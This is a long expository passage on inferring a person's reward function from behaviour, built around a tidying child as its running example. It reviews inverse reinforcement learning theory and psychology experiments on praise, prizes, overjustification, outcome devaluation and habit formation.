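The first child dislikes tidying and loves praise, while the second enjoys tidying and doesn't care about praise. Both tidy on 88% of evenings, and observing more evenings of the same kind will not distinguish them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states more generally that behaviour determines a reward only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices reveal only differences in value, so an observer needs a convention to single out one reward. He might decide that leaving the toys always earns 0, but this would give him no new evidence about the child.

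The ambiguity does no harm as long as nothing changes. If her father stops praising her, however, the first child's rate of tidying drops to 27%, while the second's may stay at 88%. Under strict shaping, the two would still behave alike, provided that the observer assigned the right reward to tidying and then hearing nothing. But the observer has no evidence about that reward while her father praises her every time she tidies. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if a change in the surroundings alters where an action leads, one can choose any immediate reward for that action in the new surroundings and find a reward function that assigns it and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The proof needs rewards that can depend on the next state, as the reward for praise does.

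Asking the child to compare small parts of an evening would help. Given a choice between a moment of praise and nothing, the first child would choose praise 95% of the time and the second 50%. Skalse and colleagues showed that enough such comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. Comparisons of whole evenings alone cannot rule out some shaping. The child's errors help the observer, as the Boltzmann learner's did, because perfect answers would reveal only the order of the options. The result assumes unlimited answers and errors that follow the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues note that people rarely meet these conditions.

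### Observing the same person in several environments

The observer could also watch the child at her aunt's house, where nobody comments on the toys. If she tidies there on 27% of evenings, he can reject the second reward function.

Rolland and colleagues determined when this kind of comparison works. In each environment, the formula for r(s, a) gives the reward in terms of the person's policy and the unknown numbers v. If the reward is the same in both environments, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action, which gives a set of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The observer can recover the reward, up to an additive constant, exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Roughly, the environments must differ enough for the equations to leave only that constant undetermined. Observing two people in the same environment can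 also be enough if they share a reward function but discount the future differently.

If the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather, the observer can't recover the full reward function, however many people he watches in however many environments. The child may love rainy evenings or hate them, but nothing she does affects the rain, so her tidying may not reveal which.

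This method assumes that her reward is fixed, which may be what the observer is trying to find out. He can combine the equations from home and from her aunt's only if her reward is the same in both places, and those from before and after the praise only if the praise did not change it. He can sometimes test this assumption, because with enough actions there are more equations than unknowns, and they may have no common solution. He would then know that no single reward of the kind he assumed, with that planner, fits both sets of behaviour. Observing more environments would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, though, because their observer already knows what the person would do everywhere.

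### Putting the whole past into the state

If the equations have no solution, a defender of fixed rewards can still enlarge the state. The proof by Carroll and colleagues that a changing reward can be recast as a fixed one shows how. For a person whose reward function changes, the defender chooses a rule U that gives a single score to everything that happens from beginning to end, including her changes of mind. The defender then redefines the state on each day as the complete record up to that day, and sets the reward to zero on every day but the last, when it is U of the whole record. This reward function never changes, and it has the same optimal policies as U.

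The theorem concerns an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, and it does not help anyone choose U. For the child, it means that a fixed reward can describe her even if a month of praise transformed what she likes. But that description does not predict what she will do. If she either tidies or doesn't on each of 30 evenings, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible records, and she lives through only one. She is never in the same state twice, so what she did last night is no evidence about tonight, because the reward function may treat the two nights in completely different ways.

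A milder version adds only her present outlook to the state, such as how much she currently cares about a tidy room. A fixed reward that takes her outlook as an input is then the same model as a reward that changes with her outlook. Much of the dispute between the two views is about wording until someone specifies what changes her outlook and by how much.

### What makes the claim testable

Limiting which reward functions are allowed can restore predictions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) lets the reward depend on the past, but only through a small memory with a fixed number of settings. A memory with two settings might record whether the child has ever been praised. If the observer notes only whether she hears praise each evening, and the reward can take three values, there are at most 6⁴ = 1,296 such reward functions.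 Topper and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, including one in which an expert fetched coffee for an office and earned more for strong coffee than for weak. A program trained on the inferred reward did at least as well as the expert in all three. They had to give the method the correct memory size, and they excluded the all-zero reward by hand.

Rolland and colleagues restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features, such as effort and praise. The fewer the features, the easier it is to find the weights. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) relies on the links between values. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she would rather not have flu. If a child tidies to help her father, she should also be willing to carry plates, and an observer can check whether she is.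 These inferences assume that people choose sensible means to their ends, so they also depend on an assumption about the planner.

The observer should also state the planner in advance, because it determines how much of a person's reward function he can recover, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed with their two kinds of learner. His assumptions must cover her beliefs too. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that a reward inferred without the relevant states can include the effects of beliefs and constraints. If the child thinks her father is listening at the door, an observer who leaves out that belief may conclude that she loves a tidy room. Assuming the wrong planner can mislead him just as badly, which is a practical problem for machines that learn from people.

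Finally, the claim should predict behaviour in conditions the observer has not seen. Rawat and Rust describe economists who estimated the preferences of Danish car owners when Denmark had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. That tax had hardly varied, so past behaviour could not directly show the effect of a lower one. The economists used the estimated preferences to calculate that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such a prediction can turn out to be wrong, unlike the statement that car owners maximise something. Economists can also test a set of purchases without assuming a particular utility function. If the purchases violate GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, no well-behaved utility function can account for them.

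### Four readings of the praised child

Suppose the child's grandmother, who walks with a stick, is staying with the family, and after a month of praise the child tidies on 88% of evenings. There are at least four possible reasons. The child may still dislike tidying and do it for praise, which she values at 3. She may have formed a habit that praise strengthened. Her reward may have changed, so that she now values a tidy room at 3 and praise at 0. Or she may have always valued her grandmother's safety at 3 and learned from the praise that a clear floor keeps her grandmother safe, without caring about the praise itself.

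An observer can then change one thing at a time and make sure the child knows about it. Her father might stop praising her, or she might quarrel with him and no longer want his praise. He might go out and never learn whether she tidied. Or her grandmother might go home, and her father might keep praising her only because he likes a tidy room. The habit figures assume that the room looks the same as usual. Each reading has to be this specific before the observer looks, because small additions change the predictions. For instance, if the first child also enjoys imagining her father's approval, she might tidy on 45% of the evenings when he is out instead of 27%.

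| Reading | Praise stops | She no longer wants praise | Nobody is watching | The reason for the praise changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward for praise | 27% | 27% | 27% | 88% |
| Habit | Near 88%, then a slow fall | Near 88%, then a slow fall | Near 88%, then a slow fall if he stays away | 88% |
| Changed reward | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Praise as information | 88%, unless she takes silence to mean that a clear floor no longer matters | 88% | 88% | 27% |

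## What praise and prizes do to children's behaviour

The rates for the tidying child came from invented values for effort and praise. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run the experiment with real children, praising them or giving them prizes and then counting what they did. If a child values praise and her reward is fixed, she should do more of what earns praise while the praise lasts, and return to her starting level once she knows it has stopped. The evidence that praise makes children do more is weak. Their behaviour after the rewards stop depends on whether they received praise or a prize, and probably on what they took it to mean.

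### Whether praise makes children comply

*Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 experiments that each changed one or more specific things parents do. Researchers asked randomly chosen parents, for example, to praise their child for obeying, or to respond to a refusal with time-out, a few minutes without company. Most of the children were between three and eight. The researchers measured compliance, which means doing what a parent asks.

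The table gives each effect as d, the gap between the two groups of children in standard deviations.

| Parent's response | Compliance seen by observers | Compliance reported by parents | Both combined, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | −0.27 | 1.19 | 0.20 (−1.18 to 1.59) |
| Reprimand | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 (0.26 to 1.19) |
| Time-out | 1.72 | 0.84 | 1.57 (0.84 to 2.29) |
| Ignoring the child | 0.36 | 1.77 | 0.88 (0.04 to 1.72) |

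With an effect size of 0.20, the average praised child would comply more than about 58% of unpraised children do. With the effect size for time-out, the average child given time-out would comply more than 94% of children not given it.

The interval for praise is wide enough to include both large decreases and large increases in compliance. Multiplying d by 1.81, a standard approximation, converts it to a change in log-odds. For a child who tidies on 27% of evenings without praise, an effect of 0.20 would mean tidying on 35%, but the interval runs from 4% to 87%. Leijten and colleagues concluded that praise "did not affect child compliance", but it would be safer to say that the seven studies behind the estimate can't show whether it does.

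The results for praise also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Parents who had practised praising tended to report better behaviour, while independent observers saw no improvement. The parents may have seen what they hoped to see, but the observers may also have missed changes at home, because most of them watched a short session in a laboratory.

Owen, Slep and Heyman had found a similar pattern in a 2012 review of 41 studies of children aged between one and a half and eleven. Reprimands consistently increased compliance, while praise had mixed results. Across 154 trials, however, parenting programmes that taught parents to praise reduced disruptive behaviour more than programmes that did not. The programmes also differed in other ways, and the advantage did not appear in the trials with longer follow-ups.

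Time-out and ignoring both withdraw a parent's attention, so their success suggests that children value it. A child playing beside her father already has his attention, so praise may add little, while time-out takes all of it away.

The experiments that Leijten and colleagues combined followed children for several weeks at most, and none tested what happens when praise stops. They therefore provide some evidence on whether praise is a reinforcer, but not on whether the reward behind it is fixed.

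### Approval after a spell alone

If approval works like food or water, it should have more effect on a child who has gone without it. Gewirtz and Baer (1958) tested this in *The effect of brief social deprivation on behaviors for a social reinforcer*. According to St. Cloud State University's *Behavioral Principles*, some children first spent time alone, others first had plenty of company, and a third group had no special treatment. The children then dropped marbles into one of two holes, and an adult responded with words. Approval had the most effect on the children who had been alone and the least on those who had just had plenty of company.

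Other researchers varied how much social reward or company people had before a task. *Differential satiation for a social reinforcing stimulus* reports that people could still learn a new task from a social reinforcer if they had received it 4 or 12 times beforehand, but not 30 or 60 times. In *The Effect of Brief Social Deprivation on Social and Nonsocial Reinforcement* (1963), 49 first-grade boys did a task in which some answers were right more often than others. Only the boys who had gone without company and then received social rewards chose each answer as often as it was right, or did better by favouring the answer that was right most often.

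A fixed reward can accommodate these results if it depends on the child's condition. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, writes the reward from an outcome as

r = u(o) × m

where u(o) is the basic value of outcome o, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the person has more of it. Suppose praise has a basic value of 3 and tidying costs 1 in effort. When m is 1, tidying is worth 2 and the child does it on 88% of evenings. When m is 0.5 the figure is 62%, and when m is 0.1 it is 33%. An experimenter can vary m by controlling how much praise the child has just heard.

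Unlike fullness from food, satiation with praise can depend on who gives it. In *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect"*, an adult said "good" to each of 40 third-graders either 2 or 16 times in ten minutes. The children then did a learning task in which either the same adult or a stranger said "good". Frequent praise beforehand made the word less effective in the task only when the same adult said it. A general appetite for praise would not produce this result, because a child who had heard enough praise would respond less to it from anyone.

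*Effects of informational input on the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* proposes that children learn how much an adult's approval means. Suppose a child thinks she is as likely to be right as wrong. If an adult says "good" after 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, hearing it raises her confidence that she was right to 80%. If another adult says it after 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, hearing it raises her confidence only to 51%. She can like approval as much as ever and still take less notice of the second adult. If so, telling children how freely an adult gives praise should change how well the praise works. The study was designed to test this on 74 third-graders.

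### When the prize stops

Psychologists think the overjustification effect occurs because people who do an enjoyable activity for the sake of something else stop seeing it as enjoyable in itself.

In a 1973 study at a nursery school, the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested how rewards affect children's interest in drawing. They selected children who had shown interest in a drawing activity during free play. They promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. Later they put the activity back in the classroom, with no certificate on offer, and discreetly recorded how much each child drew. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received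 the surprise certificate.

Under a simple fixed reward, the three groups should have drawn equally often, or, if a habit had carried over, the first group should have drawn more. Knowing about the certificate beforehand must have reduced the first group's drawing, because the certificate had no such effect when it came as a surprise.

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found a similar effect in 20-month-olds, who often help an adult without any reward. Toddlers who had received toys for helping were later less likely to help than those who had received praise or nothing. Leijten and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that praise can undermine children's motivation, but the decline in helping occurred after toys rather than praise.

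In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 studies of this kind. They mainly looked at free choice, which is what people do when no reward is on offer and they could do something else. Prizes and other tangible rewards reduced it (d = −0.34). For a child who started at 27%, that would mean a fall to about 17%. Praise increased it (d = 0.33), but this came mostly from university students. The effect was 0.43 among students and 0.11 among children, and the figure for children is too small to distinguish from zero. Tangible rewards also tended to do more harm to children than to students.

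So the prediction that behaviour returns to its starting level fits the results for praise rather well but the results for prizes badly. After praise stops, children on average seem to do about as much as children who were never praised, though some could do more and others less.

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded from a meta-analysis that rewards overall do not reduce people's interest, and that they do harm only in particular arrangements, such as promising a prize just for taking part. Deci, Koestner and Ryan objected that this analysis had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. People have little interest in a dull task for a prize to reduce, so including dull tasks would make prizes look less harmful.

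Both sides could be right about different activities. The children in the nursery school had already chosen to draw. A child who tidies on 27% of evenings may have no interest in tidying to lose, unless she makes a game of it. The overjustification effect is therefore a greater risk when a father gives prizes for drawing than when he gives them for tidying.

In 65 data sets from people with developmental disabilities, researchers have also compared how often people did something before and after a period of reward. They found no overjustification effect on average, as a simple fixed reward predicts. The comparison is close to the test for the tidying child, because it measures people against their own starting level. However, therapists generally use rewards to encourage things that people rarely do of their own accord, so these data are weak evidence about activities that people already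 enjoy.

### Praise as a reward or as a message

Parents give their two-year-old a sweet when he first uses the toilet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be the right thing to do because his parents rewarded it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked which conclusion people expect a learner to draw.

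When a child can undo what she has just done, her behaviour depends on whether she treats praise as a reward to maximise or as a message about what someone wants. Suppose the effort of tipping out her toys has a reward of −0.5, the effort of putting them back has a reward of −1, and her father gives praise worth 3 every time she puts them back. Each round gives her a net reward of 1.5, so if she wanted only to maximise her reward, she would keep emptying and refilling the box. Her father could prevent this by showing displeasure worth −3 whenever she tipped the toys out. Praise and displeasure would then cancel over each round, as the terms in potential shaping do, leaving only the effort. But if she takes his praise as a message that he wants the toys in the box, she has no reason to empty it, and he doesn't need to balance his praise with displeasure.

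Ho and colleagues tested whether people leave such loopholes when they teach. Participants had to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. In one experiment, 39 adults watched dogs take single steps, covering every possible move, and responded to each with something between a mild electric shock and a few treats. Thirty-six of them left a loop that would reward a dog for walking in circles, even by their own judgement of what dogs like. One such loop, up the path and back through the garden, gave a dog an average total reward of 1.20, on a scale where the best treat was worth 1.

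In another experiment, 37 people trained a single dog without knowing that its behaviour was scripted. They gave smaller rewards as it improved, but this did not close the loophole, and on the last day the loop still had an average value of 0.67. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of this experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, lists 24 people for whom the loop still had a positive value. In a different group, which saw seven days of perfect behaviour, the average value was lower, at 0.19, and not clearly above zero, though people still rewarded steps along the path.

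The most direct test used learners that responded to the feedback. Some were programmed to maximise reward, and others to work out which behaviour the teacher wanted. In Ho and colleagues' notation, the second kind calculates

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × Πᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

where π* is a behaviour the teacher might want, h is everything that has happened so far, and fᵢ is the teacher's response to action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that her father wants the toys put away and that he doesn't care, and that he is nine times as likely to praise her for tidying if he does want it. One word of praise makes her 90% sure, and a second makes her 99% sure. Further praise tells her almost nothing new.

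Ho and colleagues ran three versions of this test, with 180 participants in each. In one version, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had been playing in the mud. Participants used praise and scolding to get him to the bathroom along a wooden floor, avoiding a white carpet. In all three versions, both kinds of learner learnt to stay on the right path, but participants were much more successful at getting the message-reading learners to the end of it. The reward-maximising learners tended to go back and forth to collect more praise. Participants did not respond by cutting the rewards for steps along the way, and sometimes gave more.

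These results are good evidence that adults mean praise as a message, but weaker evidence about how children take it, because the learners were computer programs with no wishes of their own. The message account also doesn't explain how some teachers behaved. In the experiment with single steps, 16 of the 39 people rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Perhaps they wanted to teach it to stay out of the garden before teaching it where to go.

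### What praise tells people about what others expect

Praise can also convey a message the speaker didn't intend. If a father is delighted that his daughter has tidied her toys, she may conclude that he hadn't expected her to. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) found that adults reason this way.

In one study, 1,146 people imagined visiting a foreign country whose customs they hardly knew. In one version, the visitor sees somebody help an elderly man with his bags, and a bystander praises the helper, merely mentions the help, or says nothing. Participants then estimated what percentage of people in that country would help. The average estimate was 51% after praise, 60% after a mention and 62% after no comment. Praise also made participants think people there were less obliged to help.

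In another of their experiments, somebody with $10 gave $4 of it to a stranger. Participants guessed that people in general give $3.83 if an observer expressed no opinion of the gift, $3.40 if the observer called it "really nice", and $3.93 if the observer criticised it. They expected the giver to give $4.00 the next time after praise, almost the same as the $3.97 they expected after no opinion, but $4.49 after criticism.

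However, when Anderson and colleagues asked 100 people what somebody would do after receiving praise in an unfamiliar situation, most expected the person to repeat the action, with an average of 6.3 on a seven-point scale. The two beliefs are compatible, because a child may learn from praise both that her father likes it when she tidies and that she doesn't have to. Whether she then tidies more or less depends on how much she cares about pleasing him and about doing what he requires. The participants in these experiments were adults judging imaginary situations, so the results don't show that young children draw the same conclusions.

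### What praise tells children about themselves

Children can also learn from praise how good they are at something. In 1998 Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck reported that children praised for their intelligence coped worse with a later failure than children praised for their effort. Later attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success.

Morris and Zentall (2014), in *High fives motivate*, compared kinds of praise in 95 children aged five and six. The children heard stories in which they drew a picture successfully and their teacher praised them. The teacher might say "You are a good drawer" or "You did a good job drawing", or just say "Yea", give a thumbs up or a high five. Each child then heard two stories in which they left something out of a drawing, such as a cat's ears, and answered questions about whether they would draw again.

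| Kind of praise | Answers in favour of persisting | Average number of looks at her own errors |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a good drawer" | 43% | 10.5 |
| "You did a good job drawing" | 85% | 6.7 |
| "Yea" | 87% | 6.1 |
| Thumbs up | 91% | 5.4 |
| High five | 92% | 7.1 |

The children in the five groups rated themselves about equally before the failures. Afterwards, those who had been told they were good drawers rated themselves much lower than the rest. We would expect this if the praise had changed how they interpreted a mistake. A child who thinks that good pictures come from being a good drawer may take a bad picture as a sign that she isn't one, and expect less from trying again. Her expected reward from drawing falls, although she values a good picture as much as before.

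Morris and Zentall had no group without praise, so their experiment can't show whether calling a child a good drawer does harm or whether the other kinds of praise do good. The children also only imagined drawing the pictures. The result probably matters little for tidying, because few children doubt that they can put blocks in a box.

*Parental praise and children's exploration* (Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij, 2022) reports an experiment with 202 children aged 8 to 12 at a science museum. In virtual reality, the children tried 60 times to copy a straight line in the air without seeing what they had drawn. After each attempt, the line turned green if they had done better than usual and red if they had not. Halfway through, a parent told them "You did well!" or "You did incredibly well!", or gave no praise. The researchers measured exploration by how much the children changed their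 movements after a failure.

Praise made no difference on average, but "You did well!" led to more exploration among children with low self-esteem and less among children with high self-esteem. For a child whose self-esteem was one standard deviation below average, this praise increased the change in movement by about 3 millimetres. The more enthusiastic praise had no clear effect at any level of self-esteem. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that modest praise reassures children who doubt themselves and disappoints children who think they did better. They had predicted the result for children with low self-esteem, but not for those with high self-esteem.

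An average near zero can therefore hide effects in opposite directions, which may be one reason experiments on praise and compliance disagree so much. The museum experiment also shows that praise doesn't always encourage repetition. Hearing "You did well!" led children who doubted themselves to change what they did more after a failure.

### How much changing beliefs can explain

A fixed reward function can explain even the overjustification effect if praise and prizes change what a child believes. Suppose the effort of tidying is worth −2 to a girl, and doing what her father expects of her is worth 2. At first she thinks there is a 50% chance that he expects her to tidy, so tidying is worth 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, and she does it on 27% of evenings. After a month of delighted praise, she decides he probably doesn't expect it, and her estimate drops to 15%. When the praise stops, tidying is worth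 2 × 0.15 − 2 = −1.7, and she does it on only 15% of evenings, although her reward function hasn't changed.

A child's tidying could also fall from 27% to 15% of evenings because she has stopped making a game of it, and then the reward itself would have changed. Her father could find out which explanation is right by telling her that everyone in the family has to put their things away. If she was tidying less because of what she thought he expected, and she believes him, tidying is now worth 2 − 2 = 0 and she should do it on half of all evenings. If she was tidying less because it had stopped being a game, and she never cared much about what he expects, she should stay near 15%.

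Beliefs could explain the nursery-school experiment in similar ways. Children who had drawn for a certificate may have concluded that drawing can't be much fun if adults have to reward it. Or they may have been waiting to be offered another certificate. A surprise certificate gives children less reason to do either, because they drew without being promised anything. But the results fit a changed reward equally well, since a child who knew about the certificate could have started drawing to earn it and stopped drawing for pleasure. We can't tell which happened from the amount of drawing alone.

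The toddlers are a harder case, because a 20-month-old is unlikely to work out what other people expect from being given a toy. She might still have learnt to expect a toy for helping, and waited for one before helping again. If so, she should go back to helping as much as before once she learns that no more toys are coming. If she still helps less after that, a mistaken expectation of toys no longer explains it.

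The case for explaining these effects by children's beliefs is strongest where researchers predicted an effect before they saw it. In the experiment where one adult said "good" 16 times, the researchers predicted that a stranger's praise would still work, and it did. Brummelman and colleagues measured self-esteem before the children heard any praise. By contrast, the explanation based on nursery-school children's beliefs about certificates is a guess made after the results were known. A researcher could test it by asking children why they think they received a certificate, convincingly telling half of them that there will be no more, and recording how much each child draws during free play.

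## Whether repeated actions depend on their outcomes

When a father stops praising his daughter for tidying, he removes a reward, but he may also suggest that he no longer cares about the toys. She could be responding to either. Outcome devaluation avoids this problem by keeping an action's consequences the same and making one of them less wanted. Researchers have tried it on rats, toddlers and adults as old as 80.

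### How the test works

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then take the rat away from the lever and make the pellets less appealing, either by letting it eat a large amount of them or by giving it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets.

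Researchers must withhold the pellets during the test. Otherwise, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a rat acting out of habit would gradually stop. When no pellets come, the rat can press less from the start only if it remembers that pressing brings pellets and knows that it doesn't want them. Any rat eventually stops pressing when no food arrives, so researchers also need to compare pressing with an action whose result the rat still wants.

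In a 1982 experiment, rats that had pressed a lever 100 times for food pressed less once they no longer wanted the food, but rats that had pressed 500 times kept pressing as much as if they still wanted it. Psychologists take this persistence as the sign of a habit.

An outcome-only reward would make a pellet worth as much to a full rat as to a hungry one, so it can't explain why the rats with less training pressed less. A state-dependent reward easily explains this, but it less easily explains why the rats with more training kept working for food that had lost its appeal.

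### Children between one and four

In 2008 Klossek, Russell and Dickinson adapted the test for young children. Touching one picture on a screen played clips from one cartoon, and touching another played clips from a different one. The researchers then showed the children one of the cartoons repeatedly until they lost interest in it, and let them touch the pictures again with no clips playing.

In *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019) describe a study of children in three age groups (16 to 27, 27 to 37 and 37 to 48 months). Those aged two and over mostly touched the picture that had played the fresh cartoon. Jacquey and colleagues conclude that children under two could not choose the action that led to the result they wanted. They draw a similar conclusion from a second study, of children aged 14, 19 and 24 months, in which those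 under two did an action no more often when it achieved something they wanted than when it merely had some effect.

The younger children did have preferences, since children from 18 months upwards chose the fresh cartoon when touching the pictures played the clips again. Infants can also connect actions with results long before they are two. Jacquey and colleagues cite evidence that ten-month-olds expect a video after pushing a button and that seven-month-olds pull a cloth to bring a toy within reach. So the youngest children in the cartoon experiment may have had trouble remembering which picture went with which cartoon, or using that memory when no cartoon was in sight. A toddler who repeats a praised action may therefore like praise a great deal without repeating the action to get it.

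Children who can pass the test at two do not always act for results after that age. In a later experiment with the same kind of screen, 42 three- and four-year-olds each earned about ten clips of each cartoon. Half always had both pictures to choose from, and half saw only one at a time. The researchers then played three clips from one cartoon five times and gave every child a minute with both pictures and no clips. The children used to choosing favoured the picture for the cartoon that had not been repeated. The others touched both pictures about equally, although they had seen just as much of each cartoon.

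The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating. But studies of rats have found the same pattern, and it makes sense that choosing between two results keeps both in mind. A child who can either tidy for her father's praise or help in the kitchen for a taste of the pudding might keep track of what each job brings. She has less reason to keep track if tidying is the only job on offer.

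### Attempts to create habits in adults

If long practice turns people's actions into habits, as it does in rats, a child's motive for tidying should be harder to infer after a year of tidying for praise every evening than after a week. The main evidence that practice has this effect in adults came from a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. Thirty-one people pressed keys to earn two snacks, sixteen for one day and fifteen for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In the final test, the people with one day of practice pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

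De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to get a similar result, closely copying Tricomi's procedure in the last two attempts.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter practice | Longer practice | How it lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an electric shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | Researchers disconnected one electrode |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | Researchers removed one earpiece |
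| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials | Some coins now cost points |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | 1 day | 3 days | People ate their fill |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day | 3 days | People ate their fill |

Longer practice did not reliably produce habits in any of the experiments. In the first, people cut their responses by 74% on the side where the electrode was disconnected and by 2% on the other side. In New York, the three-day group pressed the keys about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900 times, yet both groups shifted away from the snack they had just eaten. The coin and New York snack results were about four times as likely if extra practice made no difference as if it did. The shock and noise results were too uncertain to strongly favour either possibility.

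Two more teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to repeat Tricomi's result but drew a different conclusion. Because most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day of training, they suggested that the task creates habits too quickly for two more days to add anything.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone full of crisps can reasonably keep earning them to eat tomorrow. She may also believe that a higher score is better, or press keys because she is bored. In each case she acts for a result, and the researcher mistakes her action for a habit.

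To make the loss of value more obvious, they had 107 students earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth real money. After one or three days of practice, the students read that gold would now reduce their earnings. Again, longer practice did not make people press more for the unwanted outcome. Of the 55 people with one day of practice, 31 clearly changed their behaviour, compared with 40 of the 52 with three days. If the task had created strong habits on the first day, more practice should not have made people more flexible. Perhaps those with three days of practice understood the game better.

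Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found that people who rated the supposedly unwanted outcome as more pleasant changed their behaviour less. The correlation was 0.32 in their own data, 0.20 in Pool's and 0.28 in Gera's. These correlations support their explanation, but they are weak, as the largest accounts for about a tenth of the variation in people's ranks. The real connection may be stronger, because the pleasantness rating is a rough measure. The strength of the devaluation may not be the only reason for the different result, because the new experiment also used money instead of snacks and a written message instead of eating, and had no comparison group that ate its fill.

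People sometimes keep up an apparent habit after its outcome has clearly changed in value. In *Assessing behavioral control across the adult lifespan*, Franco and Knowlton (2025) had 151 people aged 19 to 80 play chefs, who earned game money by pressing a pair of keys for each dish. After 100 rounds per dish, one dish began to lose them money. The researchers excluded anyone who could not say which one it was. In the test, people still made the losing dish 2.4 times out of ten on average, compared with 9.4 times for the dish that kept its value.

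The average is misleading, because the numbers varied so much that most people must have made the losing dish either hardly ever or nearly every time. The study estimated that an 80-year-old would make it only about 1.5 more times out of ten than a 20-year-old, and this difference could be due to chance. Those who kept making the losing dish may have done so out of habit or because they didn't care about game money. People took 0.88 seconds on average when they made it, compared with 0.71 for the other dish, so they seem to have hesitated.

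Testing people under time pressure gives better evidence that they form habits. In one experiment, people learnt which key to press for each of four symbols, some in a single session and others over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. People with four days of practice pressed the old key more often than people with one session, but only when they had to respond almost at once. When they had a little longer, both groups did equally well. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues conclude that people do form habits but can usually override them when they have time to think. So a child may be more likely to tidy out of habit when she has to be in bed in two minutes than when she has the whole evening.

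### When it pays not to think

A person can also have a good reason to act without considering the result. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, assume that planning is accurate but slow, and that habit is fast but relies on stored estimates of what each action is worth. In their model, an animal plans only if

expected gain from knowing the action's exact value > R̄ × τ

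where R̄ is the reward it usually gets per second and τ is the number of seconds that planning takes.

Suppose a child has tidied for praise only a few times and thinks that tidying is equally likely to be worth −1 or 3, while leaving the toys is worth 0. On average tidying looks worth 1, so she would tidy if she didn't think further. If she did think it through, she would have a 50% chance of discovering that tidying is worth −1, and she would then leave the toys and avoid losing 1. Thinking therefore increases her expected reward by 0.5. If it takes ten seconds and she normally enjoys 0.02 of reward per second, she gives up 0.2 by thinking, which is less than the 0.5 she gains, so she should think.

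After months of praise, she is confident that tidying is worth between 1.8 and 2.2. No value in that range would change her decision, so she gains nothing by thinking about it and should start tidying at once. If she then quarrels with her father and stops wanting his praise, tidying is now worth −1, but her stored estimate is still about 2, so she tidies anyway.

The model also predicts that an animal with two equally good actions will keep planning even after long practice, because a small change in either result would alter the best choice. This fits the preschool experiment, in which the children who were used to choosing still took into account which cartoon was stale. However, Keramati and colleagues were modelling experiments on animals, and they assumed that planning gives perfect information, which overstates its accuracy even in adults.

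If the model is right, someone who fails the devaluation test may still be maximising a fixed reward that includes a penalty for the time she spends. But an observer who sees her tidy after the quarrel would be wrong to infer that she tidied because she wanted praise that evening.

### Whether learning from reward needs reward

Practice on a task usually makes people better at it, which looks like evidence that rewards have gradually strengthened the right actions. Collins showed that memory and repetition can produce the same improvement, in the reanalysis of people matching keys to pictures. The model that fitted best gives the chance of pressing a key as

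P(key) = w × P_memory(key) + (1 − w) × P_habit(key)

The weight w falls when there are more pictures to learn than a person can hold in mind. If she can hold three and relies on memory 90% of the time when it is not overloaded, w is 0.9 for two pictures and 0.45 for six. The memory stores the result of a key press immediately, then fades as other pictures appear.

The habit part grows stronger with every press:

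new H = old H + α × (1 − old H)

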